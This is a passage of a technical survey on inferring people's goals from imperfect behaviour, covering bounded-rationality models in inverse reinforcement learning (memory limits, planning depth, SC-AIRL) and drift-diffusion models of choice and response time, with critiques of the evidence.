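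From 1,000 simulated records, ordinary Bayesian IRL inferred a ratio of −2.70 for the optimistic doctor and −2.60 for the non-adaptive one, with margins of about 0.3. These estimates understated how much both doctors cared about misdiagnosis and were too close to tell the two apart. The richer model correctly attributed optimism to one and low adaptivity to the other. This was possible only because their choices differed somewhere in the records, even though both stopped at the same point after a run of positive tests.

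The comparison favours the richer model because Jarrett and colleagues generated the data from that model and gave it the true reward. If a doctor actually weighed misdiagnosis at −2.65, a learner that fixed the ratio at −3.60 would infer a bias she does not have. The experiment shows that a learner can distinguish the biases when the goal is given, but leaves open whether it could infer the goal and the biases together.

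### Dementia diagnosis

Jarrett and colleagues also applied the model to six-monthly records of 1,737 patients in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. At each visit, clinicians could order a brain scan. The assumed reward function subtracts 1 for each scan and adds 2.5 once the clinician is more than 90 percent certain of the patient's condition.

A higher weight on the specification cost means less optimism. The last column of the table shows, for each weight, how much extra credence a clinician gives to a model of the world under which an action is worth 1 more.

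| Patients | Weight on the specification cost | Extra credence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 30% |
| With the ApoE4 genetic risk factor | 601.74 | 0.2% |
| Women | 920.70 | 0.1% |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 0.04% |

Clinicians appear mildly optimistic overall and almost perfectly neutral with the three higher-risk groups. Jarrett and colleagues note that this agrees with medical knowledge about who is at risk. The weights for the three groups look very different but imply negligible differences in behaviour.

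Jarrett and colleagues present the fitted parameters as "as-if" descriptions, meaning that clinicians act as though they had these biases. They make no claim about how clinicians think. This caution is necessary because the reward is assumed. If clinicians value certainty differently when a patient is over 75, fitting the model with a fixed reward could make the difference look like a change in optimism.

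### Limits on memory

False beliefs can also come from forgetting. Someone looking for her phone may search several unlikely rooms because she misremembers where she last used it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person whose memory of past observations and actions decays over time. At every step, she forms a belief from what she now remembers and acts nearly optimally on it. If a memory changes, her beliefs about earlier events change with it, so an observer cannot infer her current belief just by updating her previous one.

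The learner has to infer how fast the demonstrator forgets, which is fixed, and what the demonstrator currently remembers, which changes. It keeps a set of candidate forgetting rates and, for each rate, a set of memories the demonstrator might now have. After each action, it gives more weight to the combinations that made the action likely. This method, known as nested particle filtering, is fast enough to run while the demonstrator is acting.

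In the simulated test, an agent sees an object in one room of a maze and must then walk to the matching end of a corridor. The learner recovered the agent's memory limit from fewer than 100 steps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an assistant could use the estimate to decide whether a person needs a small reminder or direct advice. However, the learner was given the workings of the maze, what the agent had seen and the general form of its forgetting. The test also had no human participants.

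Timing can help distinguish forgetting from weak preferences. Suppose Nina sees in the morning which of two kitchens has the apples, has a 90 percent chance of still remembering after each hour, and guesses if she has forgotten. She will go to the right kitchen 95 percent of the time after one hour and 77 percent after six. If she merely cared little about apples, the delay would make no difference.

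### Separating rewards from beliefs

Each of these methods must assume something else to infer beliefs, because behaviour depends on Q-values. Rawat and Rust explain in their 2026 survey that Q-values combine rewards with expectations about what will follow. A learner can often explain a high Q-value either by a high reward or by the demonstrator's expectation of a better next state. Nina may go upstairs because she enjoys the climb or because she thinks the apples are there.

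An experimenter can separate a person's beliefs from their tastes by changing only one of them. Telling Nina about the swap changes her beliefs but not her tastes, so if she then goes downstairs, she wanted an apple. Reddy and colleagues instead set known goals, which fixed the reward and left the beliefs to be inferred.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how many yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty a learner must see to infer how a person weighs one kind of mistake against the other. It proves that more uncertain problems make these preferences easier to identify, and that they can reveal exact preferences even when the person decides suboptimally. For example, a doctor who considers a missed illness nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment should treat any patient whose chance of illness is above 10 percent. If every patient is almost certainly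 ill or almost certainly healthy, her decisions fit nearly any threshold, so a learner needs to see how she treats patients whose chances are between 5 and 15 percent.

Another approach is to record more than actions. In *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 400 older adults who described aloud how they would walk through a supermarket to buy ingredients. The task and its reward were the same for everyone. The learner inferred a rationality parameter from each person's route. It used the length of speech, the pauses and the number of exchanges with the assessor to infer how much effort each step took. Two people who chose the same route could therefore receive different profiles.

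To test the method, Kang and colleagues simulated two groups that differed in effort and in the quality of their choices but had matching totals for time and speech. The inferred parameters distinguished the groups almost perfectly, while the totals could not. The extra data separate effort from the quality of choices, but not from beliefs. The method computes everyone's Q-values from the real layout of the shop, so a shopper who confidently misremembers where the bakery is will appear to care little about taking a good route.

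## Inferring goals from people who plan only so far

Planning depth is the number of steps ahead for which a demonstrator works out the consequences of her actions. A demonstrator who plans only a few steps ahead makes different mistakes from one who is forgetful or misinformed. For example, she may remember a building perfectly and still take a wrong turn because she has not worked out where it leads.

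### A dead end that looks like a short cut

In this maze, Nina (N) wants to reach the kitchen (K), and each step costs her 1. She knows the floor plan.

```
+-------------------+
| .   .   .   .   . |
|   +-----------+   |
| N   .   .   . | K |
+---------------+---+
```

The best route goes up, along the top row and down again, and takes six steps. The bottom corridor leads straight toward the kitchen but ends at a wall.

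Suppose Nina looks two steps ahead and judges each square by its distance from the kitchen, ignoring walls. Two steps along the corridor would leave her two squares away, while two steps along the upper route would leave her four away, so she takes the corridor. When she looks again, the square at the end of the corridor is one away from the kitchen, so she continues to it. She would have had to look six steps ahead to see that the upper route was better.

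A Boltzmann model based on perfect plans makes this walk very unlikely. Each step into the corridor adds two steps to her journey, one in and one back. At β = 1, the model gives a mistake of that size a 12 percent chance, so the chance of three in a row is about one in 590. At β = 2, it is about one in 170,000. A lower β would make the walk more likely, but it would also make mistakes more likely everywhere else.

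Suppose there is also a printer at the end of the corridor, and that the printer and the kitchen are equally likely goals beforehand. Once Nina reaches the end, a learner using the Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of the printer. A learner that models her as looking two steps ahead predicts the same walk for either goal, so it assigns them equal probability until she stops or turns back.

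Nina needs some estimate of what lies beyond the two steps she plans. If she counted only the rewards within two steps, both directions would look equally bad, because the kitchen is further away. She must also sometimes plan more than two steps ahead. With a fixed depth of two, she would never leave the dead end, because every way out starts by moving away from the kitchen.

### Planning in short bursts

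*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) models a demonstrator who plans a little, acts on the plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. Each time she plans, a search budget limits how many states she may examine. The budget is random, as though she repeatedly decided whether to examine another state, choosing to do so with probability q, and stopped searching the r-th time she decided against it. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, the budget averages 38 states.

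She searches with a noisy version of A\*, a standard planning algorithm. It gives each state a score f, the cost of reaching that state plus an estimate of the cost from there to the goal. Ordinary A\* always examines the state with the lowest score next. In the noisy version,

P(examine state s next) ∝ exp(−f(s)/γ)

where γ sets the amount of noise. When the budget runs out, she heads for the last state she selected. The exponential rule therefore applies to her thinking instead of her actions, and she carries out her partial plan exactly.

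The learner's method, sequential inverse plan search, is a particle filter like the one for forgetful demonstrators. Each particle combines a possible goal with a partial plan for reaching it. The learner extends a plan only when it runs out. It occasionally drops poor particles and tries new ones, either by proposing a goal near the demonstrator's current position or by replanning from the point where a particle's path diverged from the demonstrator's actual path.

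The learner needs much less computation because it does not have to work out a complete policy for every goal in advance. In a puzzle with about 100,000 states, it needed 3.3 seconds of preparation, while a Bayesian IRL program that used the Boltzmann rule needed 55 minutes.

In that puzzle, an agent crosses a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. Eight people watched ten paths, six of which included backtracking or failure, and judged at regular intervals which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of sequential inverse plan search and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann learner. On one path, the Boltzmann learner kept favouring the wrong gem after the agent had turned back, because its model of action noise makes an agent fairly likely to undo its own moves.

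The study with eight people was a small pilot, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested accuracy separately on four kinds of problem with known goals. Three quarters of the way through a path, their method ranked the true goal first 67 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the problem. A Boltzmann learner that was given all the paths in advance did better on every problem, at 80 to 100 percent, although it gave the true goal a lower probability on three of the four. Without the paths in advance, the Boltzmann learner did no better than chance on two of the problems, because its calculations had not converged. Much of the new method's practical advantage therefore comes from needing less computation. The test also favoured the new method somewhat, since its own planning model had generated the imperfect paths. On paths from five people, the new method ranked the true goal first 79 percent of the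 time in the gem puzzle and 73 percent in a word-building puzzle.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

A person can also plan well for the wrong goal, or slip while carrying out a good plan. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds both kinds of mistake to the planner with a search budget. At each step, the demonstrator may briefly confuse her goal with a similar one, and she may take a random action instead of the one she planned.

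The first experiment used the gem puzzle, with 18 people and 16 paths. On one path, the agent uses its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and then can't open the second. People recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would fail. The Boltzmann learner instead shifted towards inferring that the agent wanted the yellow gem, the only one it could still reach without a key. The learner evaluates actions by their true consequences, so it treats an action that puts a gem out of reach as evidence that the agent doesn't want that gem.

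In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", they concluded that it was trying to write "pear". The Boltzmann learner assigned higher probability to words such as "reap", which took fewer moves to reach from "paer".

The full model's correlation with people's average judgements was 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.86 in the second, higher overall than that of any version with one kind of mistake removed. However, models with only action noise fitted slightly better when the agent in the gem puzzle had taken just a few false steps. The Boltzmann learner also did well on planning mistakes in the word puzzle, probably because the agent corrected them within a move or two. Simple noise is a fair substitute for limited planning only when mistakes are brief and reversible.

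Later work has combined limited search with the Boltzmann rule. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the demonstrator updates her Q-value estimates with a short search at each step, then uses them to choose an action by the Boltzmann rule. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, apply a similar idea to a robot arm. Given one to three demonstrations, a vision-language model proposes short programs that might describe the person's intent, and a planner scores how rational the demonstrations would be under each. In new scenes, the robot's success rate was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three, than that of a robot whose vision-language model worked without these scores. This comparison shows that checking guesses against a planner helps, but it does not isolate the effect of limiting how far ahead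 the planner searches.

### Inferring how long someone thought

The search budget in these models is random, but its distribution is the same for everyone. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer a separate budget distribution for each person or group, together with the reward function. One of their examples shows why the Boltzmann rule cannot account for limited planning. An agent prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to it in an open maze. In another maze, the orange star is just as close, but the route is harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star instead. The true values are the same in both mazes, so a Boltzmann model must predict the same behaviour. A learner that recognised the agent's planning limit could help by pointing out the first turning towards the orange star.

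In their model, the demonstrator draws a budget b at each step and runs a planning algorithm for b rounds. The learner never sees b, so it averages over the possibilities:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b | person) P(a | s, reward, b)

Running a planner separately for every possible budget would usually take too long. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using algorithms that improve their answer round by round and can stop at any point. A learner that runs such an algorithm for 20 rounds also obtains the answer for every smaller budget.

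Jacob and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated agents in mazes with five exits of different value. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The model predicted 44 percent of their next moves, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann model and 16 percent for a model that assumed everyone searched 20 steps ahead. This comparison is weaker than it appears, because guessing among four directions would score 25 percent, more than either alternative, and the agents followed the same model being tested. The model recovered how many steps each agent searched almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors entirely to the inferred rewards. Even in this setting, knowing how far the agents planned did not guarantee that the model would infer their goals correctly.

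Another experiment used a communication game with nearly 47,000 rounds of human play. A speaker describes one of three colours, and a listener has to pick it out. The budget is the number of steps of reasoning about the other player. Suppose the target is a bluish purple and one of the other colours is also purple. A speaker who does not think about the listener says "purple". One who does think about the listener might reason that a listener who takes words literally would pick the target 50 percent of the time after "purple" and 80 percent after "blue". In the model, she chooses words in proportion to these chances, so she says "blue" 62 percent of the time. A learner that ignored this reasoning would misjudge which colour she meant.

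In chess, the budget is the length of a tree search, and the task is to predict a player's next move. Across all three tasks, the model matched or outperformed Boltzmann models, and the inferred budgets correlated with measures of the player's skill, the partner's skill and the difficulty of the task. These correlations suggest that the budgets measure something real. The chess results provide little evidence about inferring goals, because both players can be assumed to want to win.

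### Foresight that changes with the situation

A limited horizon can also reduce the learner's computation. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) describes a route model that uses a computationally intensive planner with random choices for the first H steps from the driver's path, then switches to a faster one that follows the best route to the destination. Raising H therefore increases the computation. A horizon of ten steps predicted routes at least as well as an infinite one. This does not mean drivers plan only ten steps ahead, because the model assumes that they follow the best route perfectly beyond the horizon.

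*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) treats planning depth as changing from moment to moment within a person. Earlier experiments had found that people plan less far ahead under time pressure and may abandon a line of thought when it leads to a large loss. The paper's method, SC-AIRL, builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), in which a discriminator learns to tell a person's actions from a program's, using a reward function that scores each action. The program learns to earn that reward, which makes its actions harder to tell apart from the person's.

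SC-AIRL trains several programs on one shared reward function. Each adds up the reward over a different number of steps h and relies on a learned estimate for everything after that. Once training is complete, a router learns from the person's recorded actions how much weight to give each program in each state:

P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) πₕ(a | s)

Here πₕ is the policy with depth h, and p(h | s) is the router's weight. Training the router at the same time as the policies made predictions worse.

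Depth in this method measures foresight only indirectly. It determines how much a policy relies on rewards from its own practice runs and how much on a learned estimate. Depth changes the training signal only because these estimates are imperfect.

Kim and colleagues fitted the method separately to each participant in two simulated tasks. In one, 52 people crossed roads on foot within 30 seconds, and the policies had depths of 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, and the depths ranged from 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched what people did in episodes not used for training.

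| Model | Pedestrian crossing | Highway overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several depths, weights fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

For pedestrians, most of the gain over standard AIRL came from using a single short horizon, and letting depth change with the state added three points. On the highway, the changing weights contributed about half of the gain. Part of the rest came from removing a term, unrelated to depth, that standard AIRL includes and SC-AIRL leaves out. Removing this term alone raised highway accuracy to 64.4 percent. In one highway run, giving the four policies equal weight reached 68.8 percent, compared with 72.0 percent for the router.

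None of these comparisons replaces the four planning depths with four policies that differ in some other way. The router learns from people's actions, so blending any sufficiently varied policies might improve its predictions. The results are therefore stronger evidence for a flexible mixture than for people changing their planning depth.

People left the controls alone in 79.4 percent of the held-out highway moments, so a baseline that always predicted "do nothing" would have matched behaviour cloning and beaten SC-AIRL.

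SC-AIRL does better when the programs are used to simulate pedestrians. Its simulated pedestrians crossed successfully 8 percentage points more often than the real participants, compared with 27 points more often for standard AIRL. Those simulated by behaviour cloning crossed successfully 14 points less often than the participants, even though behaviour cloning predicted single actions better.

### Anxiety, impulsivity and inferred depth

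If inferred planning depth measures something about a person, it might be related to questionnaire scores. Pedestrians who reported more anxiety varied less in depth between situations, with a correlation of −0.30 (p = 0.033). The correlation weakened to −0.23 (p = 0.11) after controlling for task performance. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of similar size when they simulated pedestrians whose mixture of depths never changed with the situation. Anxious people may therefore differ in their overall mixture of depths rather than in how they adapt it.

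The correlation also depends on how long the router trains. It was −0.08 for the router that predicted new episodes best and −0.34 for the one that predicted them worst. Because the correlation was stronger when the router predicted new behaviour less well, the trait measure is hard to trust without a new sample.

Kim and colleagues compared impulsivity with how planning depth changed near a vehicle. Among drivers, the change's correlation with motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking, was 0.29 (p = 0.048), or 0.42 (p = 0.003) after controlling for task score. Among pedestrians, the correlation with the same control was −0.25 (p = 0.08). The signs may differ because drivers as a group shifted towards deeper policies near a car and pedestrians towards shallower ones, so in both tasks the more impulsive people made their group's usual shift more strongly. But the drivers' shifts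 were poorly reproducible, with correlations of only about 0.2 between training runs.

### Whether better prediction means a better reward

SC-AIRL's better predictions do not show that it learned a more accurate reward function. Its rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 with those of standard AIRL for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. The rewards from two SC-AIRL training runs correlated only slightly more, at about 0.80 and 0.87. The predictions improved a great deal while the rewards changed little, so most of the improvement must have come from the model of planning. Behaviour cloning, which learns no reward, predicted single actions even better.

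The model also attributes much of people's behaviour to planning rather than to the learned reward. For pedestrians, the learned reward favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten combinations of road position and distance from a car that Kim and colleagues examined, yet people waited more often than they stepped forward in six of them. Perhaps people do want to keep moving and wait only because they foresee a collision. They might equally dislike being near cars, in which case the model has mistaken part of their preferences for planning. The policies were also trained on hand-written rewards for how an episode ended, such as a penalty for a collision, so the learned reward never guided them alone.

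A more accurate reward should help most when circumstances change, but Kim and colleagues tested the inferred reward only on held-out episodes with new maps and traffic under the same rules. They do not treat it as the participants' true reward.

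## Sequential sampling models of choice and response time

Planning models use a person's actions to infer how much she thought. Sequential sampling models, in which noisy evidence builds up until she acts, also predict how long each choice takes. The most widely used of these is the drift-diffusion model (DDM), which psychologists developed for quick choices between two options.

### Building the model step by step

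Suppose Nina is looking at the apple and the orange again, and a hundred times a second something comes to mind that favours one of them, such as the apple's crispness or the orange's smell. Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, suggest that the brain compares foods in roughly this way, retrieving the learned value of one feature after another and adding up these values.

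Each thought moves a running total one step towards the apple with 55 percent probability, and otherwise one step towards the orange. If Nina acts on her first thought, she takes the apple 55 percent of the time. If she waits until one fruit is ten steps ahead, she takes the apple 88 percent of the time, after 76 thoughts on average. If she waits for a lead of six steps, she takes the apple 77 percent of the time, after 32 thoughts on average.

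The DDM is what this walk becomes as the steps get smaller and more frequent. In a short time dt, the evidence x changes by

dx = v dt + dW

where dW is random noise with mean zero and variance dt. The drift v is the average speed at which evidence accumulates. Nina takes the apple when x reaches the boundary a, and the orange when it reaches −a. The ten-step walk corresponds to a drift of 1 per second and a boundary of 1.

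The model also has a starting point and a non-decision time. The starting point is zero if Nina begins without a bias, and closer to one fruit's boundary if she leans towards that fruit. The non-decision time is the time she takes to see the fruit and move her hand. The response time is the decision time plus the non-decision time.

### From Wald's test to two formulas

The idea comes from the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method that Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed independently during the Second World War. An inspector checking whether a batch of goods is sound or faulty examines items one at a time. After each item, she updates the ratio between the probability of her observations if the batch is sound and their probability if it is faulty. She stops when the ratio passes an upper or lower limit. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with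 the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues explain in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* that the logarithm of this ratio follows a random walk between two boundaries, and that the walk turns into the DDM as the observations become more frequent. Psychologists began using such walks to explain response times in the 1960s, and Roger Ratcliff introduced the diffusion version in a 1978 theory of memory.

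With an unbiased start, the model gives

P(choose the better option) = 1/(1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. At zero drift, the mean decision time is a².

The first formula follows from Wald's test. If the drift is equally likely to be v or −v, evidence x gives log odds of 2vx in favour of v, so a person who stops at the boundary a has log odds of 2av of being right. The second formula comes from calculating the average evidence at the moment of choice in two ways. Evidence moves by v per unit of time on average, so this average is v times the mean decision time. It is also a times the chance of being right minus a times the chance of being wrong, which equals a tanh(av). The mean decision time is therefore a tanh(av)/v.

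The table shows both results for a boundary of 1.

| Drift | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 |

As the drift rises from 2 to 3, the choice probability hardly changes, but the decision time falls by almost a third. Response times therefore let a learner distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one, which it can barely do from choices alone.

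If the drift equals the difference in value between the options, the first formula is the Boltzmann rule with β = 2a. The boundary a then determines both how cautious a person is and how noisy their choices are, so a person who requires twice as much evidence has twice the rationality parameter. If Nina lowers her boundary because she is in a hurry, her β falls even though her tastes have not changed.

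The starting point acts like a default policy. In the earlier example, Nina would take an orange 20 percent of the time without thinking. The DDM reproduces this if she starts one fifth of the way from the apple boundary to the orange boundary, because with zero drift she reaches the orange boundary one time in five. Once she has a preference, the match is only approximate. With a boundary of 1 and a drift of 1 towards the orange, she takes it 56 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent under the information-cost formula with β = 2.

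### Monkeys and moving dots

In a classic test of the model, a monkey watches a patch of dots. Some dots move together to the left or right while the rest jump at random. The monkey reports the common direction by looking at one of two targets. Boahen (2013), in *BioE332 Lecture 2*, reproduces the results of a 2002 experiment by Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen, in which two rhesus monkeys could answer as soon as they were ready. The monkeys were right 82 percent of the time when about 7 percent of the dots moved together. They took about 0.8 seconds to answer when there was no common motion, and half as long when 51.2 percent of the dots moved together.

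The two formulas come close to these results. If the drift is proportional to the share of dots moving together, the monkeys' accuracy determines av for every share. Their mean times at the two extreme shares then determine the non-decision time, about 330 milliseconds, and the mean decision time when there is no motion, about 500 milliseconds. This leaves no parameters to adjust for the four shares in between.

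| Dots moving together | Mean time for correct answers (ms) | Time from the formulas (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 826 | (used to fit) |
| 3.2% | 806 | 809 |
| 6.4% | 758 | 765 |
| 12.8% | 675 | 657 |
| 25.6% | 542 | 517 |
| 51.2% | 423 | (used to fit) |

The calculation is rough because it pools the two monkeys, but every prediction is within about 25 milliseconds. Brain recordings also suggest that the boundary has a physical counterpart. Bogacz and colleagues describe neurons in the parietal cortex whose firing rate rises while a monkey watches the dots, and the moment this rate reaches a fixed level predicts the monkey's response.

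### Choosing snacks under time pressure

Unlike judgments about the dots, choices between snacks depend on what a person likes. Milosavljevic and colleagues asked eight hungry students to rate 50 snacks from −2 to 2 and then to choose between pairs of them, about 750 times without time pressure and 750 times as quickly as possible. Each student had to eat the snack they had picked in one randomly selected trial, which gave them a reason to choose well.

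Without time pressure, the students chose the snack they had rated higher 83.2 percent of the time and took 574 milliseconds on average. Under pressure, they chose it 75.7 percent of the time and took 426 milliseconds. A DDM with drift proportional to the difference in ratings fitted both conditions well. The fitted boundary was lower under pressure for all eight students, and the reported average fell from 0.102 to 0.060. The effect of rating differences on drift hardly changed, at 0.123 without pressure and 0.127 with it.

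A learner who saw only the hurried choices and assumed the unhurried β would conclude that the students cared less about which snack they ate. In the DDM, most of the change comes from caution instead, though the drift also seemed to vary more from choice to choice under pressure. With only eight students, neither that increase nor the fall in accuracy was statistically significant.

### More options and shifting attention

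The DDM has two boundaries, so it does not directly describe a choice among three fruits. Race models give each option its own running total and choose the option whose total reaches a common threshold first. *The simplest complete model of choice response time* (Brown and Heathcote, 2008) proposes a version in which each total rises in a straight line. Choices still vary because the starting levels and speeds differ from one occasion to the next. The straight lines allow exact formulas for any number of options.

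Race models and the DDM make different predictions about choices between two good options. In the simple DDM, only the difference in value matters, so Nina takes as long to choose between two excellent fruits as between two mediocre ones. In a race model, higher values make both totals climb faster, so she decides sooner between the excellent fruits. Bogacz and colleagues compared the DDM with five other models and found that all but the race model reduce to it under suitable conditions. The race model therefore takes longer on average than the DDM to reach the same accuracy.

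The attentional DDM, which Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel introduced in 2010, makes the drift depend on where a person is looking. In their data on snack choices, the item a person was not looking at counted for about 30 percent of its value. Suppose an apple is worth 3 to Nina and an orange 2.2. While she looks at the apple, the drift is proportional to 3 − 0.3 × 2.2, or 2.34 towards the apple. While she looks at the orange, it is proportional to 2.2 − 0.3 × 3, or 1.3 towards the orange. If she spends less than about 36 percent of the time looking at the apple, the evidence on average favours the orange, which she likes less. A learner that ignored her gaze could wrongly infer that she prefers the orange when an eye-catching display had drawn her attention to it.

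Attention can also move between the attributes of the options, such as price and quality. Decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed in 1993, uses this to explain why an extra option can change how people choose among the others. Suppose Nina is choosing between a café with excellent, expensive food and one with plain, cheap food. Researchers have found three effects of adding a third café:

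- **Similarity:** a café much like the expensive one, and just as good, takes most of its customers from the expensive one.
- **Attraction:** a café that costs as much as the expensive one but is slightly worse makes people choose the expensive one more often.
- **Compromise:** a café that is more extreme than one of the first two can make that one look like a sensible middle choice, and so more popular relative to the other.

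The Boltzmann rule forbids all three, because under it a new option reduces the probability of every existing option by the same proportion.

In decision field theory, each café has a running total. At each moment Nina thinks about one attribute, and the totals rise for the cafés that do well on it and fall for the others. When she thinks about quality, two similar expensive cafés rise together and split the choices that either would have won alone, which produces the similarity effect. The totals also suppress one another, most strongly when the cafés are alike. The slightly worse café soon has a negative total, and suppression by a negative total works in reverse, so it raises the total of the similar but better café. This produces the attraction effect. Mutual suppression also accounts for the compromise effect.

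Suppression takes time to build, so the theory predicts that the attraction and compromise effects will grow as people think longer, and experiments have found that they do. A learner therefore cannot assume that slower choices are always closer to what a person would choose from the original pair. But mutual suppression may not be the only cause of such effects. *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* proves that a model that accumulates evidence as probabilities can also violate the Boltzmann rule's restrictions.

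### Learning from one choice to the next

The standard DDM treats repeated choices as independent. *A reinforcement learning diffusion decision model for value-based decisions* points out that fitting the standard model discards the order of the choices and the feedback after each one. Modeling a person who is still learning what she likes requires a drift that changes with experience.

Bian, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments*, describe how researchers combine the DDM with reinforcement learning. After each choice, the person moves her estimate of the chosen option's value part of the way towards the reward she received:

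new Q = old Q + η × (reward − old Q)

Here η is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. On the next occasion, the drift is a constant c times the difference between the two Q-values. If the starting point is unbiased, the choices follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 2ac. Suppose c and the boundary a are both 1, and the difference in Q-values grows from 0.5 to 1 as Nina tries the fruits. Her chance of taking the better fruit rises from 73 to 88 percent, and her mean decision time falls from 0.92 to 0.76. Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts the change in her choices but not the change in her decision time.

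Bian and colleagues also allow for lapses, in which a person guesses with a drift of zero. They applied the model to a task in which people with and without depression judged whether a cartoon face had a short or long mouth, and earned rewards more often for one of the two answers. People with depression were engaged less of the time and took longer to decide when they were.

Ignoring lapses can badly distort the estimates. In simulations with a true c of 2, a model that assumed constant engagement estimated c at about 1, half the true influence of value on choice. A model that allowed for lapses but ignored response times was right about 80 percent of the time about whether a person was engaged, and the full model, which also used response times, did better. The simulated data came from the full model, so these comparisons favour it.

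### Turning across traffic

A driver waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic has to decide before the gap closes. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* models this decision with a DDM whose boundaries move closer together as the oncoming car approaches:

b(t) = ±b₀ f(TTA(t))

TTA is the time until the car arrives, and b₀ sets the overall level of caution. The function f is an S-shaped curve that is close to 1 when the car is far away, one half when TTA equals τ, and close to 0 when the car is about to arrive. The driver therefore decides on less evidence when the car is near, since she needs enough time to complete the turn.

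If τ is 4 seconds, and f is 0.88 when the car is 6 seconds away and 0.12 when it is 2 seconds away, the driver needs about seven times as much evidence at 6 seconds as at 2. A learner that applies the Boltzmann rule with a constant β could mistake a hasty turn in front of a near car for a preference for risk, when the driver had run out of time to judge the gap.

### Slow errors

With an unbiased start, the simple DDM predicts, nearly always wrongly, that errors take exactly as long on average as correct choices. It predicts this because every path to the wrong boundary mirrors a path to the correct one and is less likely by the same factor, exp(−2av), however long the path is. When Roitman and Shadlen's monkeys saw 6.4 percent of the dots moving together, their errors took about 830 milliseconds and their correct answers about 760.

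Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, report that human errors are typically slower than correct responses when a task is difficult or the instructions stress accuracy, and usually faster when a task is easy or the instructions stress speed.

Defenders of the DDM explain both slow and fast errors by letting the model's parameters vary from trial to trial. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate slow errors with two equally common drift rates. With the higher rate, responses take 400 milliseconds and 5 percent are wrong. With the lower rate, they take 600 milliseconds and 20 percent are wrong. Most errors come from the slower trials, so errors average 560 milliseconds and correct responses 491. Varying the starting point instead makes errors faster than correct responses, because most errors occur when the evidence starts near the wrong boundary and soon reaches it.

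These additions make the model more flexible, but Ratcliff and McKoon argue that data can still contradict it. Making the task harder should change only the drift, so the other parameters must keep the same values at every level of difficulty. They tested this with 15 students and the moving dots task. As the task became harder, accuracy fell from 94 to 58 percent. The slow end of the response times lengthened by as much as 300 milliseconds, while the fast end changed by less than 40, much as the model predicts when only the drift falls.

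### Do the boundaries fall with time?

Slow errors may also occur because people require less evidence the longer they deliberate. With constant boundaries, a slow choice is just as likely to be right as a fast one. If the drift is always 1 and Nina takes the better fruit in 88 percent of her fast choices but 73 percent of her slow ones, her boundary must have fallen from 1 to 0.5.

*Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, 2019) turns this reasoning into a statistical test. The paper proves that the choices and response times for any pair of options with a non-zero drift are compatible with only one drift and one boundary shape. The test estimates both and checks whether they would produce the observed spread of response times. A DDM may therefore fail the test even if its boundary can take any shape. The test assumes that the drift is the same every time a person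 faces the same pair, so it does not cover the trial-to-trial variation that Ratcliff and McKoon rely on.

Brain recordings offer some support for falling boundaries. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which part of the rise in monkeys' neural activity did not depend on the evidence and was steeper when the monkeys were under pressure to be quick. Such a rise has the same effect as a falling boundary, because it reduces the evidence needed to reach the level that triggers a response.

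The behavioural evidence is mixed. Ratcliff and McKoon note that the response times in Roitman and Shadlen's experiment were distributed almost symmetrically, whereas the DDM predicts a long tail of slow responses. Jochen Ditterich explained the symmetry with a model in which evidence accumulates faster as time passes. Students who did the same task did produce the long tail. In the snack experiment, letting the boundaries fall improved the fit of the simple DDM, but not that of the version whose drift and starting point vary between trials.

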